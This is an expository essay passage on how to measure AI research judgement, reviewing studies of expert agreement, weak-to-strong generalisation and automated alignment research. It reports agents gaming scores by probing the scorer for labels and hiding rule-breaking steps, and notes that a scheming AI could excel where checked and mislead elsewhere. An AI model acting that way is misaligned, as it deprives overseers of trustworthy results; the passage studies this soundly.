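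A high score would show that the oracle makes the same choices as the expert. An oracle with better taste would sometimes choose differently and lose a point each time.

### The score of a perfect judge

Suppose the expert picks the better proposal with probability h and the oracle with probability p, and their mistakes are independent. They agree when both are right and when both are wrong, so

agreement = hp + (1 − h)(1 − p).

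If the expert is right 75% of the time, an equally good oracle will agree with the expert on 62.5% of the pairs. A perfect oracle will agree on 75%, because it loses a point on every pair the expert got wrong. An oracle that copies the expert's choices, mistakes included, will score 100%.

The table gives the oracle's expected score for experts of different ability.

| Expert's accuracy | Oracle right 50% of the time | Oracle right 75% of the time | Oracle right 90% of the time | Perfect oracle |
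|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 70% | 82% | 90% |
| 75% | 50% | 62.5% | 70% | 75% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 25% | 50% | 37.5% | 30% | 25% |

If the experts do no better than guessing, every oracle scores 50%, however good it is. If most experts share a mistake, as physicists did about the aether, a better oracle gets a lower score.

Agreement still provides some information when the experts are fairly good. Two experts who are each right on 75% of pairs, with independent mistakes, agree with each other on 62.5% of them. An oracle that agrees with each expert on 75% of pairs may be better than both. By the earlier sample-size formula, the charity would need about 110 pairs to distinguish 75% agreement from 62.5%.

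But the oracle could also reach 75% agreement without being any better than the experts. Suppose the oracle and an expert are each right on 75 of 100 pairs, and the expert also makes half of the oracle's 25 mistakes. The two will then agree on 75 pairs, the same number as a perfect oracle and the expert would. An oracle trained on the experts' own papers could easily share that many of their mistakes.

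A very high score would even limit how good the oracle could be. Whether or not the mistakes are independent,

|p − h| ≤ 1 − agreement,

because two judges whose accuracy differs by 20 points must disagree on at least 20 pairs in 100. An oracle that agreed with the expert on 95% of the pairs could be at most five points more accurate. The charity would have learned that its oracle was not far ahead of the expert.

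### Ninety-two pairs of safety proposals

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) reports how well AI models predict which AI safety research proposals experienced researchers prefer. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals in answer to 45 questions. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in the field scored the proposals from 1 to 5, with four of the ten assigned to each proposal. They first scored it on their own, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

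The researchers barely agreed at first. When one of them preferred one proposal to another, a researcher from the other pair had the same preference 53% of the time. Discussion did not raise agreement overall, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement rose only for preferences that the first researcher held with strong confidence, from 59% to 68%, and the second figure comes from just 65 comparisons.

For the final test, Baig and colleagues kept only strongly confident preferences in which the two scores differed by at least two points, and they limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs. They estimate that other researchers agree with 77% of the labels. A stricter estimate, based only on other researchers who scored both proposals in a pair, is 83%, but they could calculate it for only 50 of the pairs.

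The best model, Fable 5, agreed with 60% of the labels. None of the others agreed more often than guessing could explain. The models disagreed with the labels partly because they gave too much credit to proposals that answered the original question well, although they had been instructed to concentrate on the research itself. When the two proposals answered different questions, Fable 5 agreed with 69% of the labels, so it must have done much worse than chance on the 18 pairs in which both proposals answered the same question.

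Baig and colleagues conclude that models perform worse than human researchers on this test. Some readers disputed this because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not, and the researchers had also scored close to chance before the discussions. One of the test's creators accepted that a fairer conclusion might be that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed the proposals. But he argued that a good reasoning model can use its thinking time at least as well as people use a staged discussion. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% when it could think for longer, but the other models did not reliably improve.

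Another reader objected that neither side could judge the proposals properly, because the researchers spent about six minutes reading and scoring each one and four minutes discussing it, and the models could not search the web. Both objections are fair, so the result shows only that models in August 2026 were poor at predicting these ten people's considered preferences. It does not settle whether models have worse taste than people. The scores are also imprecise, with a margin of error of about ten points either way for each model.

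A model could also score higher than 77%. If the researchers who supplied the labels and those who checked them were equally accurate, and their mistakes were independent, each group was right about 87% of the time, and a perfect model would score about 87%. But one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 labels, so a model could also raise its score by learning what that person likes.

Filtering makes the labels more reliable, but it also removes many of the pairs on which experts are unsure and leaves the judgements they were surest of. The charity's panel was sure that the enzyme project was a bad idea, so its verdict would probably have passed the filter and become a label. An oracle that preferred the project would then have lost a point.

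Recordings of the discussions show why the researchers disagreed. In 17% of cases one of them had misread the proposal, and in 9% one did not know about earlier work. An AI that noticed such a mistake could point it out, and the researcher could check immediately. In another 23% they had different expectations, for example about how well a technique would work, which only experiments could settle. In 21% they gave different weight to importance, novelty and the chance of success, or judged these differently. At least some of those disagreements were about what makes research valuable, so neither person may have been wrong.

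### Marking arguments instead of conclusions

People who cannot agree on a conclusion may still agree that a particular argument for it is bad. Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) used this in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* to test judgement on questions with no accessible right answer, such as whether people have free will. Their dataset, LMCA, contains short texts that defend a position, objections to those texts, and experts' ratings of the objections. A model rates the same objections, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

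One of the texts tries to derive a moral conclusion from purely factual premises. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia thinks Bertie has a moral duty to marry Madeline, and that she is never wrong about anything. The conclusion is that Bertie has this duty.

The better objection is that the second premise contains an "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. Objecting that the first premise contains one is a mistake, because that premise only reports what she believes. Three experts gave the objection to the second premise at least 0.95 out of 1, and the objection to the first between 0 and 0.05. Claude Opus 4 gave the objection to the first premise 0.9.

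The experts could see which objection was better without settling whether moral conclusions can ever follow from facts. Similarly, the charity's panel might recognise that one of the oracle's arguments for the enzyme project was bad, even if it could not tell whether the project was the best of the twenty.

By August 2026, LMCA contained 1,461 objections to 560 texts. It makes up 60% of the Conceptual Reasoning Index. The other 40% is split equally between the ACCoRD consistency tests and 407 multiple-choice questions on decision theory, the study of rational choice. The index runs from 0 for random guessing to 100 for the highest possible score on every part.

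On LMCA, a score of 100 would mean that a model had reproduced the human ratings exactly. Cooper and colleagues expect an ideal judge to score only about 85, because the ratings contain some random error and an ideal judge would not repeat it. The highest score they expect from good reasoning on the whole index is therefore

0.6 × 85 + 0.2 × 100 + 0.2 × 100 = 91.

The best model in August, Opus 5, scored 73.6.

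A model that scored 95 on LMCA would be better than the ideal judge at predicting the ratings, but probably not at judging arguments. Emery Cooper rated all but 16 of the objections, so such a model would probably have learned her habits. A model whose judgement was better than any philosopher's would score about 85, and so might a weaker model that had learned some of those habits. A weak model could also use style to predict the ratings, because in the 2025 version the long objections written by the researchers were almost always strong, while AI-written ones were disproportionately weak.

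Experts agree with one another much more on LMCA than models agree with them. That supports the idea that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions, and contrasts with the low agreement about safety proposals. But the LMCA raters also had more time. Four to six people independently rated each of about 50 objections, then spent seven or eight hours discussing them. The raters work closely together and use a detailed set of rules, so they may share some mistakes.

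A model can sometimes improve the ratings used to test it. When the 2025 version was in preparation, Cooper looked again at the ratings on which she disagreed most with the strongest AI raters. Cooper and colleagues also let raters add a new rating, while keeping the original on record, if someone pointed out something they had missed, such as another way to read the text.

The charity could copy this procedure by showing panel members the oracle's objections to their choices and counting how often they changed their minds. If they often found they had overlooked a fact, that would be evidence that the oracle notices things they miss. It would be better evidence than the first round of agreement, provided the oracle had not merely persuaded them. But Cooper could only correct mistakes she could recognise. A physicist in 1870 might have reconsidered an objection to the aether and still given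 it a low mark.

### Better designs and disputed questions

Experts can also compare an AI's work directly with a leading researcher's. They may judge the AI's work to be better, whereas a test of whether the AI makes the same choices as the researcher can at best show that it is as good as the researcher.

Political scientists Hall and Myers (2026) did this in *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?*, using the work of James Snyder, a leading scholar of American politics and Hall's former doctoral adviser. They asked 19 models from OpenAI and Anthropic to propose studies of cause and effect in American politics. Each model read summaries of 22 of Snyder's papers as examples and made 15 attempts. In total, the models produced more than 260 usable proposals.

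Doctoral candidates in American politics, and AI models, then compared the proposals with condensed versions of Snyder's highly cited papers. Nobody told them who had written which. Hall and Myers chose human graders who did not know Snyder's work well. For each pair the graders answered two questions, which roughly separate experimental taste from strategic taste:

- Which design would answer its own research question more convincingly?
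- Which proposal would teach people more about something important in American politics, if nobody yet knew the answers?

On design, GPT-4 beat Snyder in only 9% of comparisons. Older models often suggested comparing states that had adopted a policy with states that had not, which is weak because the two groups may differ in many other ways. Almost all the leading models released since January 2026 did better than Snyder. They had learned to look for natural experiments, in which chance has already divided people into similar groups. Close elections are a typical example, since the places where a party narrowly won are much like those where it narrowly lost.

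This is fairly good evidence that the new models' designs are better than even a leading expert's published ones. Noticing that two groups of states are not comparable is much easier than thinking of a comparison that works, so doctoral candidates can probably judge designs they could not have invented. But many of Snyder's papers are decades old, and some of the models' advantage may come from methods that have become common since. The graders also judged proposals rather than finished studies, and a convincing design can still fail because nobody kept the necessary records.

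Overall, the graders found the models' research questions substantially less valuable than Snyder's, but the human graders did not consistently agree about which questions were better. Hall and Myers suggest that models may lack a sense of what makes political research important. They also suggest that the quality of a question may not be a meaningful concept in such a subject, and that people may value a question partly because a person asked it.

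If graders agree only as often as chance, their preferences cannot measure anybody's strategic taste. This is the 50% row of the table, where a perfect oracle and a coin flip get the same score. It is therefore unclear how much the overall preference for Snyder's questions means, since an AI that chose better questions than any political scientist could have got the same result.

The lack of agreement also does not show that all the questions are equally good. The graders might each have had firm but different priorities, as Hume's readers of Ovid and Horace did, or they might have been close to guessing. Asking them to judge the same pairs again a month later would help to tell which, because graders with firm priorities would mostly repeat their choices, unlike graders who had guessed.

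### What a whole field rewards

Ten researchers are a small sample, and some AI developers prefer to learn from the behaviour of thousands. In *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, Tong, Li and colleagues (2026) used citations for this. They define scientific taste as the ability to judge and propose ideas with potential for long-term impact, and cite Hume to support treating the scientific community's verdict as the standard.

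Scientific Judge is a model trained to pick the more cited of two papers from their titles and abstracts. The researchers collected 720,341 pairs of papers. In each pair, the papers came from the same field and about the same time, but one had many more citations. The best version of the model was right on 82.7% of 1,000 test pairs, up from 69.7% before training. GPT-5.4, which had no special training for the task, got 81.6% right.

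What the model learned also applied to newer papers and to review scores. It was right on 83.1% of pairs of papers published in 2025, after the period its training covered, and it picked the paper with the higher review scores in 88.5% of pairs submitted to a large machine-learning conference. The untrained models in *TastyBench* had done badly at a similar task, but the trained model's success means that their failure does not show that citations are unpredictable.

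An AI could become better than every expert at predicting which papers scientists will cite, and people could confirm this by waiting for the citations, much as forecasts on Metaculus are checked against outcomes. But scientists may overlook good work. Gregor Mendel published his laws of inheritance in 1866, and biologists largely ignored them until 1900. A model trained on the citations of the 1880s would have learned to rate papers like Mendel's as unimportant. Tong and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss papers whose influence comes late.

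They also trained a second model to propose ideas that Scientific Judge would prefer. A panel of three other AI models preferred its ideas to those of the untrained version in 81.5% of cases. But nobody carried out the ideas, so the model may have learned only to write the kind of abstract that AI judges expect to become popular.

Gong, Li and Zhou (2026), in *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences*, object to citations for another reason. Citations build up over years, so an editor deciding whether to publish a paper cannot yet see them. They also depend partly on the authors' contacts and the journal's prestige. Gong and colleagues therefore trained models on which journals had published which papers in eight social sciences.

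The researchers reduced each paper to a short pitch that gave the research question and the theory, but left out the methods, the results and the names of the authors and journal. Each model had to predict which of four journal tiers had published the paper, so guessing would be right 25% of the time. The best model's accuracy in each subject ranged from 55.0% in public administration to 85.5% in psychology.

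In management research, a panel of 48 journal editors and editorial board members rated 120 pitches. Excluding pitches where the vote was tied, the panel's majority vote was right 41.6% of the time. A small trained model was right on 59.2%, and eleven leading general-purpose models averaged 31.1%.

The model had therefore learned something about journals' decisions that the people who help make them could not reproduce. One explanation is that training on thousands of decisions cancels out random mistakes. Suppose journals choose the right tier for 70% of papers and make random errors on the rest. A model that learned the pattern behind the correct decisions could be right every time, although it would match only 70% of the journals' decisions. It would then have better judgement than any of the editors it learned from.

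Mistakes that editors share do not cancel out. If every good journal undervalues studies that find no effect, a model trained on the journals' decisions will undervalue those studies too. This bias will raise the model's score by making its predictions of those decisions more accurate. Gong and colleagues therefore treat a journal's tier only as a proxy for quality.

The comparison also put the editors at a disadvantage. The panel saw only the pitches, while journals had made their decisions after seeing whole papers. Some pitches may have described dull questions that the authors had answered unusually well. The model was trained on 4,479 examples of how such pitches ended up, so it could learn which topics tend to appear in which journals.

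If the charity trained an oracle on past funding decisions, the oracle might be better than any one panel member at predicting what panels approve, because it could correct for a tired reviewer or a careless reading. But if funders had always rejected projects like the enzyme one, the oracle would learn to reject them too.

### Matching papers that nobody has written yet

IdeaTaste, the comparison of AI proposals with papers from 2026, also uses the research community as its standard. To measure how closely the proposals matched the papers, Zhong and colleagues divided each idea into five parts, including the problem, the approach and the research plan, and had an AI model decide which parts were the same. They gave more weight to matches on parts that papers rarely share.

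The 2026 papers seldom matched one another closely, scoring only 11% to 14%. The AI proposals averaged about 18% of this human level overall and came closer in the literature they cited, at 26%. Writing up to 17 times as many proposals did not bring them up to the human level.

These figures show that the agents chose differently from human researchers, but not that they chose worse. *How Is Automated Research Evaluated?* (2026), a survey of ways to test AI research, separates three things such tests can measure: whether an AI works on the same topics as people, whether it rediscovers a published idea, and whether experts find its ideas new. An AI could do well on one and badly on another. Chen, Zhao and Cohan (2026), in *Measuring the Gap Between Human and LLM Research Ideas*, set out to describe how AI ideas differ from human ones, because most earlier tests had only rated ideas one at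 a time.

In Zhong and colleagues' own results, choosing the model that matched the most human ideas would have meant choosing the one whose proposals expert reviewers rated lowest. That model, Llama 4 Scout, received an average overall rating of 22.5 out of 100, the lowest of the six models tested. DeepSeek-V4-Flash matched far fewer ideas but received 46.9, close to the 49.5 that reviewers gave the human papers. Reviewers also rated its contribution higher than that of the human papers, at 63.5 compared with 54.0. The exact ratings are uncertain because there were only 16 proposals from each model.

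The reviewers' marks may also be biased. Nobody told the reviewers which proposals came from AI, but they labelled 86% of the AI proposals as AI-generated, along with 39% of the human papers. If they expected AI ideas to be poor, they may have marked them down.

The results of IdeaTaste also seem to conflict with those of Hall and Myers's test on what AI does well. Zhong and colleagues found that agents often chose the same problems as people but rarely the same approaches, and they conclude that turning a problem into a concrete approach is the agents' main weakness. Hall and Myers found that design was a strength of the newest models. Differences in subjects and models may explain some of this. There are also many good ways to study a problem, and even human papers rarely match one another's approaches. If an AI designed a better experiment than anyone else, the experiment would count as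 a mismatch in IdeaTaste and as a win in Hall and Myers's comparison.

When the reviewers gave low marks to AI proposals that matched no human paper, they were partly predicting that the proposals would fail. They rated these proposals 26 points below comparable human papers on expected success, compared with 15 points below for proposals that did match a paper. But experts can be wrong when they predict that an unfamiliar idea will not work, as the charity's panel was about the enzyme project.

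Later papers could provide a better test. Zhong and colleagues intend to keep comparing new proposals with the research that follows them. They could also keep the old proposals and compare them with papers from 2031. Proposals from an AI that was ahead of its field might match few papers in the first year and many more five years later, whereas proposals that were merely odd would probably never match many. The proposals would have to stay secret, because researchers who read them might follow their suggestions. The wait could also be long. Proposals written in 1870 by an oracle that doubted the aether would have matched almost nothing for years, and perhaps little until after Einstein's 1905 paper.

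## Does judgement proven on quick tests carry over to slow questions?

By the earlier estimate, the charity could need 26 years to learn that its oracle is right 70% of the time and its panel 60%. It could learn much sooner how well the oracle answers questions that a laboratory can settle in a week, such as which of two compounds will block an enzyme. Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2025 that developers should train and test an AI where results come quickly, and then rely on the same judgement where they don't.

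This is a bet on generalisation, or how a system trained on one kind of task behaves on another. People make similar bets about each other, as when a hospital asks a doctor with thousands of correct diagnoses to plan its services for the next decade. That is often sensible, because weighing evidence and admitting uncertainty help with both jobs, but it sometimes goes badly because planning also needs skills the doctor never used in diagnosing patients.

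Research judgement may carry over from quick projects to slow ones because many of the same mistakes occur in both. For example, comparing volunteers for a drug with patients who refused it is misleading whether the study lasts ten weeks or ten years. An AI that learned to spot this mistake in short studies would probably spot it in long ones too.

But slowness is only one reason a question may be hard to score. The enzyme project takes eight years, but at the end a drug either slows the disease or it doesn't. It takes minutes to consider whether a philosophical argument is any good, yet people may still disagree about it after 2,000 years. Judgement might carry over from quick questions to slow ones, but not from questions with clear answers to questions without them.

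### Formal, empirical and conceptual work

In his essay on automating alignment research, Carlsmith divides research by how people can evaluate it. They can check formal work with proofs and empirical work with experiments. Neither helps much with conceptual work, so people have to rely on whether the reasoning seems right to them. He expects conceptual work to be the hardest to evaluate, partly because people have a worse record of evaluating it. Biologists and physicists have been fairly good at discarding bad ideas, since anyone who doubts a result can ask for another experiment. Philosophers and people who forecast the distant future have no similar way to settle doubts, so bad ideas can last indefinitely.

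Carlsmith's categories do not depend on how much hard thinking the research takes. Einstein's theory of relativity was a conceptual breakthrough, but Carlsmith doesn't count it as conceptual research, because people could evaluate it with mathematics and experiments.

This distinction helps the case for transfer. Suppose two laboratories measure how long brain cells take to reabsorb a chemical after releasing it. One gets about 1 millisecond, the other gets about 10, and each gets its own result again when it repeats the experiment. The first laboratory may have measured how fast the chemical drifts out of the gap between cells instead of how fast the cells reabsorb it. More measurements alone would not reveal this, so somebody has to ask whether the experiment measures what the researchers think it does. An AI must learn to ask that kind of question to become good at ordinary biology, and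 companies that want to sell AI for drug research have a commercial reason to teach AI to ask it.

People can check what an AI notices more easily than what it misses. Suppose an AI reviews 100 papers and reports a conceptual mistake in 30 of them, and experts confirm all 30. Its developers can reward it for those. They don't know how many of the other 70 papers contain mistakes that neither the AI nor the experts saw, so they can't penalise it for missing them, even if it missed more than it found.

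Carlsmith also sets aside scheming AIs, which strategically pursue a hidden objective. A scheming AI could do excellent work wherever people check it and mislead them elsewhere, so good results on quick tests would be no evidence about its unchecked work. If AIs aren't scheming, he thinks alignment research that resembles ordinary science should be about as easy to automate as other sciences, but he is less confident about the part that resembles philosophy.

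### Weak teachers and strong students

Researchers can already study a small-scale version of this problem, called weak-to-strong generalisation. A strong AI model learns a task from a weaker model's labels, some of which are wrong. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for an AI more capable than they are. Researchers hope the strong model will work out what the task is and do it better than the weak model.

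Whether this happens depends on the kind of mistakes the teacher makes. Like the model trained on journals' decisions, the student can overcome random mistakes more easily than predictable ones. If the teacher always prefers the longer of two answers, the student may learn to do the same. The charity's panel shares a belief about the enzyme, so a student might learn that belief too.

The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

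PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (strong ceiling − weak supervisor).

The strong ceiling is the accuracy the strong model reaches when it learns from correct labels. Suppose the weak supervisor is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that is right 75% of the time has recovered 15 of the 20 missing points, so its PGR is 0.75. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than the supervisor. A PGR of 1 means it reaches the ceiling despite the supervisor's wrong labels, though in this example it would still be wrong 20% of the time.

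Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced this set-up in 2023. On language tasks, they trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and it performed close to the level of GPT-3.5. This recovered only part of the gap between the weaker model's performance and GPT-4's full ability. All three models are now long out of date.

In April 2026, Anthropic researchers gave the problem to AI agents. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6. Each could propose ideas, train models, analyse the results and share its findings with the others. Leike, who had argued that judging research is easier than doing it, was one of the researchers. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot answers is better. The weak and strong models were both small, so that each training run took less than two hours.

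Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 within five days, after a combined 800 hours of work that cost about $18,000. With the 60% teacher and 80% ceiling of the earlier example, those scores would equal 64.6% and 79.4% accuracy.

The comparison favours the agents, since they worked far more hours, could invent new methods and could submit solutions for scoring without limit. Even so, it shows that AI can make fast progress on a real research problem when solutions can be scored.

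The agents' methods carried over less well the more the tasks or model differed from those the agents had used to find them. The researchers tried two of the methods on mathematics and coding problems, changing only the settings. The best one worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's unaided answers, which were much worse for code. The researchers also tried one of the agents' best methods on a much larger model, Claude Sonnet 4, with Anthropic's own training system. It improved the score by half a point, which could easily be chance. Wen and colleagues suspect they failed to bring out what the larger model knew, and they did not try every way of doing so.

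The agents also found ways to raise the score without solving the problem. In the mathematics task, they noticed that the most common answer to a question was usually right. In the coding task, they ran the code. Some extracted correct labels from the scoring system by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score went up. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. Some of the tricks also worked on test problems of a deliberately different kind, so those problems did not expose them.

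This matters for any plan that relies on transfer, because training on a score can teach an AI to do good research and can also teach it to find out what earns a high score. Researchers caught the agents' tricks because they could inspect the work and compare it with correct labels. If the charity's oracle had learned the second skill, its advice on the twenty proposals might be whatever its makers' scoring system would have rated highly, and nobody would have correct labels to compare it with.

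### Taste when trying is cheap

The agents did better when people gave each of them a different broad direction to start from. When they chose their own directions, they soon settled on the same few approaches, such as having the strong model learn from its own predictions. But several agents succeeded in directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Claude also wrote a large pool of specific ideas in advance, and many that sounded principled did not work.

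Wen and colleagues write that if people judge taste only by how well the chosen directions turn out, it is debatable "whether we need taste or just diversity". An agent that tries everything doesn't need to know beforehand what will work.

That is a fair point about experiments that take two hours, because if one direction in 20 works, a team can try all 20 in 40 hours. If each experiment takes eight years, trying all 20 one after another would take 160 years. The charity wants an oracle because it can't try everything, so success through quick trial and error is weak evidence of the skill it needs. A better test would count how many attempts an AI needs, as TasteVal does.

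The researchers say their problem can be graded by outcomes, but that real deployment would also involve fuzzier goals, such as whether a method suits a company's existing systems. They found the agents' ideas much quicker to understand and verify than to invent, but expect that to change if developers reward only results. They also think a general solution to weak-to-strong supervision would help with problems that can't be graded by outcomes. They believe the bottleneck in alignment research is now moving from having ideas to designing good evaluations.

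### Ten known failures

A second study, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested whether agents could fix faults in AI models. It covered ten faults that public tests already measure, including deception, inventing facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, wrote a short paper describing its method, and trained a small model for about 30 minutes. Another program then scored the result on three to five tests. For each test it calculated the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

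share closed = (new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score).

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 80% of the gap on one test and 20% on another scores √(0.8 × 0.2), or 40%. One that closes 90% on the first and nothing on the second scores zero, although its ordinary average is 45%.

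The agents' top methods reduced all ten faults, including on a further test for each fault that the agents never saw. The methods selected for further testing also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. Transfer to new tests of the same fault depended on variety, however. When Chen and colleagues let agents work on only one test, the improvement did not carry over. An AI trained on one kind of quick task may likewise learn a narrow skill. Training on many kinds would make this less likely, because fewer narrow skills work on all of them.

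For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of two and a half years in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the faults. Each researcher had up to eight hours. For each fault, the best agent method beat the best human method, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching.

But the researchers never saw how their ideas scored and could not improve them, while the agents' best result was the highest of about 150 attempts. Luck would raise that maximum even if every method were equally good. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat the comparison as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose or build the tests, agents search for promising methods, and people refine what the agents find.

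A separate comparison is better evidence about judgement. Chen and colleagues started 30 new runs from the researchers' ideas and compared them with 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. The runs that started from human ideas did no better. The agents seem to have been about as good as experienced researchers at deciding where to begin, at least when people had chosen the problems and the agents could use a score to correct course every half-hour or so.

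Automated monitors examined 1,601 runs and found cheating in about 38 of them (2.4%). Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, and some hid a step that broke the rules. Chen and colleagues excluded those runs.

They also limit their conclusion to faults that people already know how to measure. They contrast these with hard-to-supervise work, such as scalable oversight and finding out what a model secretly knows, citing Bowkis and colleagues' warning that an AI's errors there could go unnoticed. The study is good evidence that agents can do alignment research on measurable faults, but it doesn't test whether the same agents would make good choices in hard-to-supervise work.

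### Where the newest models fall short

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, covers both kinds of task. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that the model succeeds at half the time. On METR's largely software tasks, the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and it has reached up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers.

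Results were weaker where success depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, much as they had on LMCA's rated objections. The weakness in designing evaluations matters because Wen and colleagues see that work as the new bottleneck.

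Models are also improving at designing evaluations. Newsroom America reports that METR rates Opus 5.5 and other new models "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". That is hard to reconcile with the finding that no design was useful, unless a design can meet the bar without being useful. Matt Putz, a METR researcher, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

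OpenAI has found a similar gap inside the company. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that, in October, its agents completed 46% of the research tasks from staff that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs and 25% of those that involved writing code to run models for users. On METR's checkable tasks, models still succeed about 46% of the time when the work would take a person 27 hours. The models and standards differ, so these figures can't give the size of the gap, but they do show that a long time horizon on test tasks doesn't guarantee an equally long one at work.

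### Judgement, elicitation or measurement

There are several possible reasons for the weaker results, and they have different implications for the charity.

The models may lack judgement. When METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 in June, the model solved some software problems that no earlier public model had solved. But on a more open-ended research task, it made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information to prioritise. These are failures of taste, and they resemble the drop in TasteVal scores when Jaffe and Sherburn withheld the scoring.

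Or the models may have the judgement without using it. Researchers use the term elicitation for getting a model to use an ability it already has. Wen and colleagues found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps, from idea to plan to full experiment. Without the steps, the agents often started with a small test of an idea's main assumption, as an experienced researcher would. Someone who had seen only the agents that followed fixed steps might have concluded that the model didn't know how to plan research.

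Finally, the measurements may be at fault. METR's staff decided which evaluations were useful, and they may have missed the point of an unfamiliar one or rejected a good one because METR already had something similar. Any test of agreement with people can penalise judgement that is better than theirs, and the scores for philosophical arguments may have this weakness.

Each explanation suggests a different check. If the problem is elicitation, better instructions or a little training on similar tasks should raise the scores quickly. If the problem is measurement, METR's staff should also reject many evaluations written by experienced colleagues when they don't know who wrote which. They could also build a few of the rejected designs and see whether these reveal anything new about the models. If the models lack judgement, their designs should keep failing after all of this.

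On present evidence, a real gap in judgement probably accounts for much of the difference. The poor choices METR saw in June included basic mistakes about what to measure, not just departures from a human opinion about style. Models that were ahead of their judges would be unlikely to combine such mistakes with strong coding. The gap also seems to be shrinking. But a future model that was better than METR's staff at designing evaluations might also get low marks from them, and METR could not tell it from today's models by the marks alone.

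### The missing answer key

A more basic objection to any attempt to show that judgement transfers from one task to another is that somebody has to score both. If people could score the slow or fuzzy task, they would not need to rely on transfer. Anthropic conceded part of this when it announced the August study, saying that measuring the success of alignment research is "enormously challenging".

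All three terms in the formula for PGR are accuracies, so measuring them requires an answer key. The charity has no answer key for which of the twenty proposals is best. It doesn't know how often its panel is right, how often the oracle is right, or how well the oracle could do with perfect training, so it can't calculate even a rough PGR.

For questions that are only slow, the charity could track how the oracle's lead over the panel changes as the wait gets longer. Suppose the oracle leads by 20 percentage points on questions that take a month to resolve, 14 on those that take a year and 11 on those that take three years. The lead falls by about 6 points each time the wait grows twelvefold. If that continued, the oracle would still lead by about 9 points on questions that take eight years.

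This would be reasonable evidence, though not proof. The lead might collapse at five years because longer projects depend on discoveries that nobody has made yet. The charity would also have to collect enough three-year results, or use old ones that the oracle hadn't read about.

Fuzzy questions have no such curve, because waiting longer doesn't produce an answer. Two oracles could have identical records on every question people can score and give opposite advice on the rest, so people couldn't use the records to choose between them. Someone who trusts one of them must also rely on a belief about how AIs learn, for example that an AI that reasons well in 50 varied subjects is unlikely to reason badly in the next.

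Researchers can at least test beliefs of that kind by using tasks that have an answer key and pretending they don't. There are two main proposals for doing this.

### Questions that experts can score and novices cannot

In the first, novices stand in for today's experts. Developers train an AI using only the judgements of people who know little about a subject, then ask experts to mark its answers. Researchers call this sandwiching because the AI's ability lies between the novices' and the experts'.

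The charity could ask medical students to label old research questions that its panel can answer with confidence. Suppose the students are right 60% of the time, a model trained on their labels 85%, and the same model trained on the panel's answers 90%. The PGR is then 25/30, or about 0.83, so the training method has overcome most of the students' mistakes.

The useful questions are those that novices get confidently and predictably wrong, because random mistakes are easy to overcome. Suppose one person in 1,000 has a disease, and a test always detects it but also wrongly flags 1% of healthy people. Among 1,000 people, the test will flag the one who is ill and about ten who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 9% chance of having the disease. Many novices would say that person almost certainly has it. If a model learned from novices who answered 99% and still answered 9%, it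 must have drawn on something other than their opinion.

The comparison has a serious weakness because the model was probably trained on thousands of textbooks that explain this calculation. The novices' labels only have to prompt it to use what experts wrote, but no textbook contains the insights that today's experts lack. Burns and colleagues gave a similar warning in 2023, and added that a model trained on so much human writing may imitate human mistakes more easily than a small AI model's mistakes.

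Developers could reduce the first problem by using knowledge that experts have not published, such as a company's unreported experiments. Success would then be better evidence that the model can go beyond its teachers by reasoning, but only for the step from novices to experts. The step from experts to something better may be harder, because years of argument and experiment have failed to remove the mistakes experts still make.

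### Finished research the model has not seen

The second proposal uses research whose outcome people know but the AI doesn't. Developers would train an AI on quick tasks, show it the state of a long project at some point, and ask it what to do next. They would then compare its choice with what happened.

Unpublished records of past projects can test an AI's judgement on slow questions without anyone having to wait years for the results. Suppose a laboratory has full, unpublished records of several long projects. At 40 points in those projects, the teams had five possible experiments and eventually ran all of them, so the laboratory knows which was the most useful. An AI that guessed at random would pick the right one about eight times. If an AI picked the right one 20 times and the decisions were independent, the chance of doing at least that well by guessing would be about 1 in 46,000.

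Few laboratories have records like these. Researchers usually publish the route that worked and leave out the alternatives they tried first. Automated research may help. Wen and colleagues note that their agents record every idea and setting that failed, and suggest using the logs to train later agents. Developers could also keep some logs out of training and use them as tests. But the logs would mostly describe quick computer experiments, and judgements about slow questions are the hardest to test.

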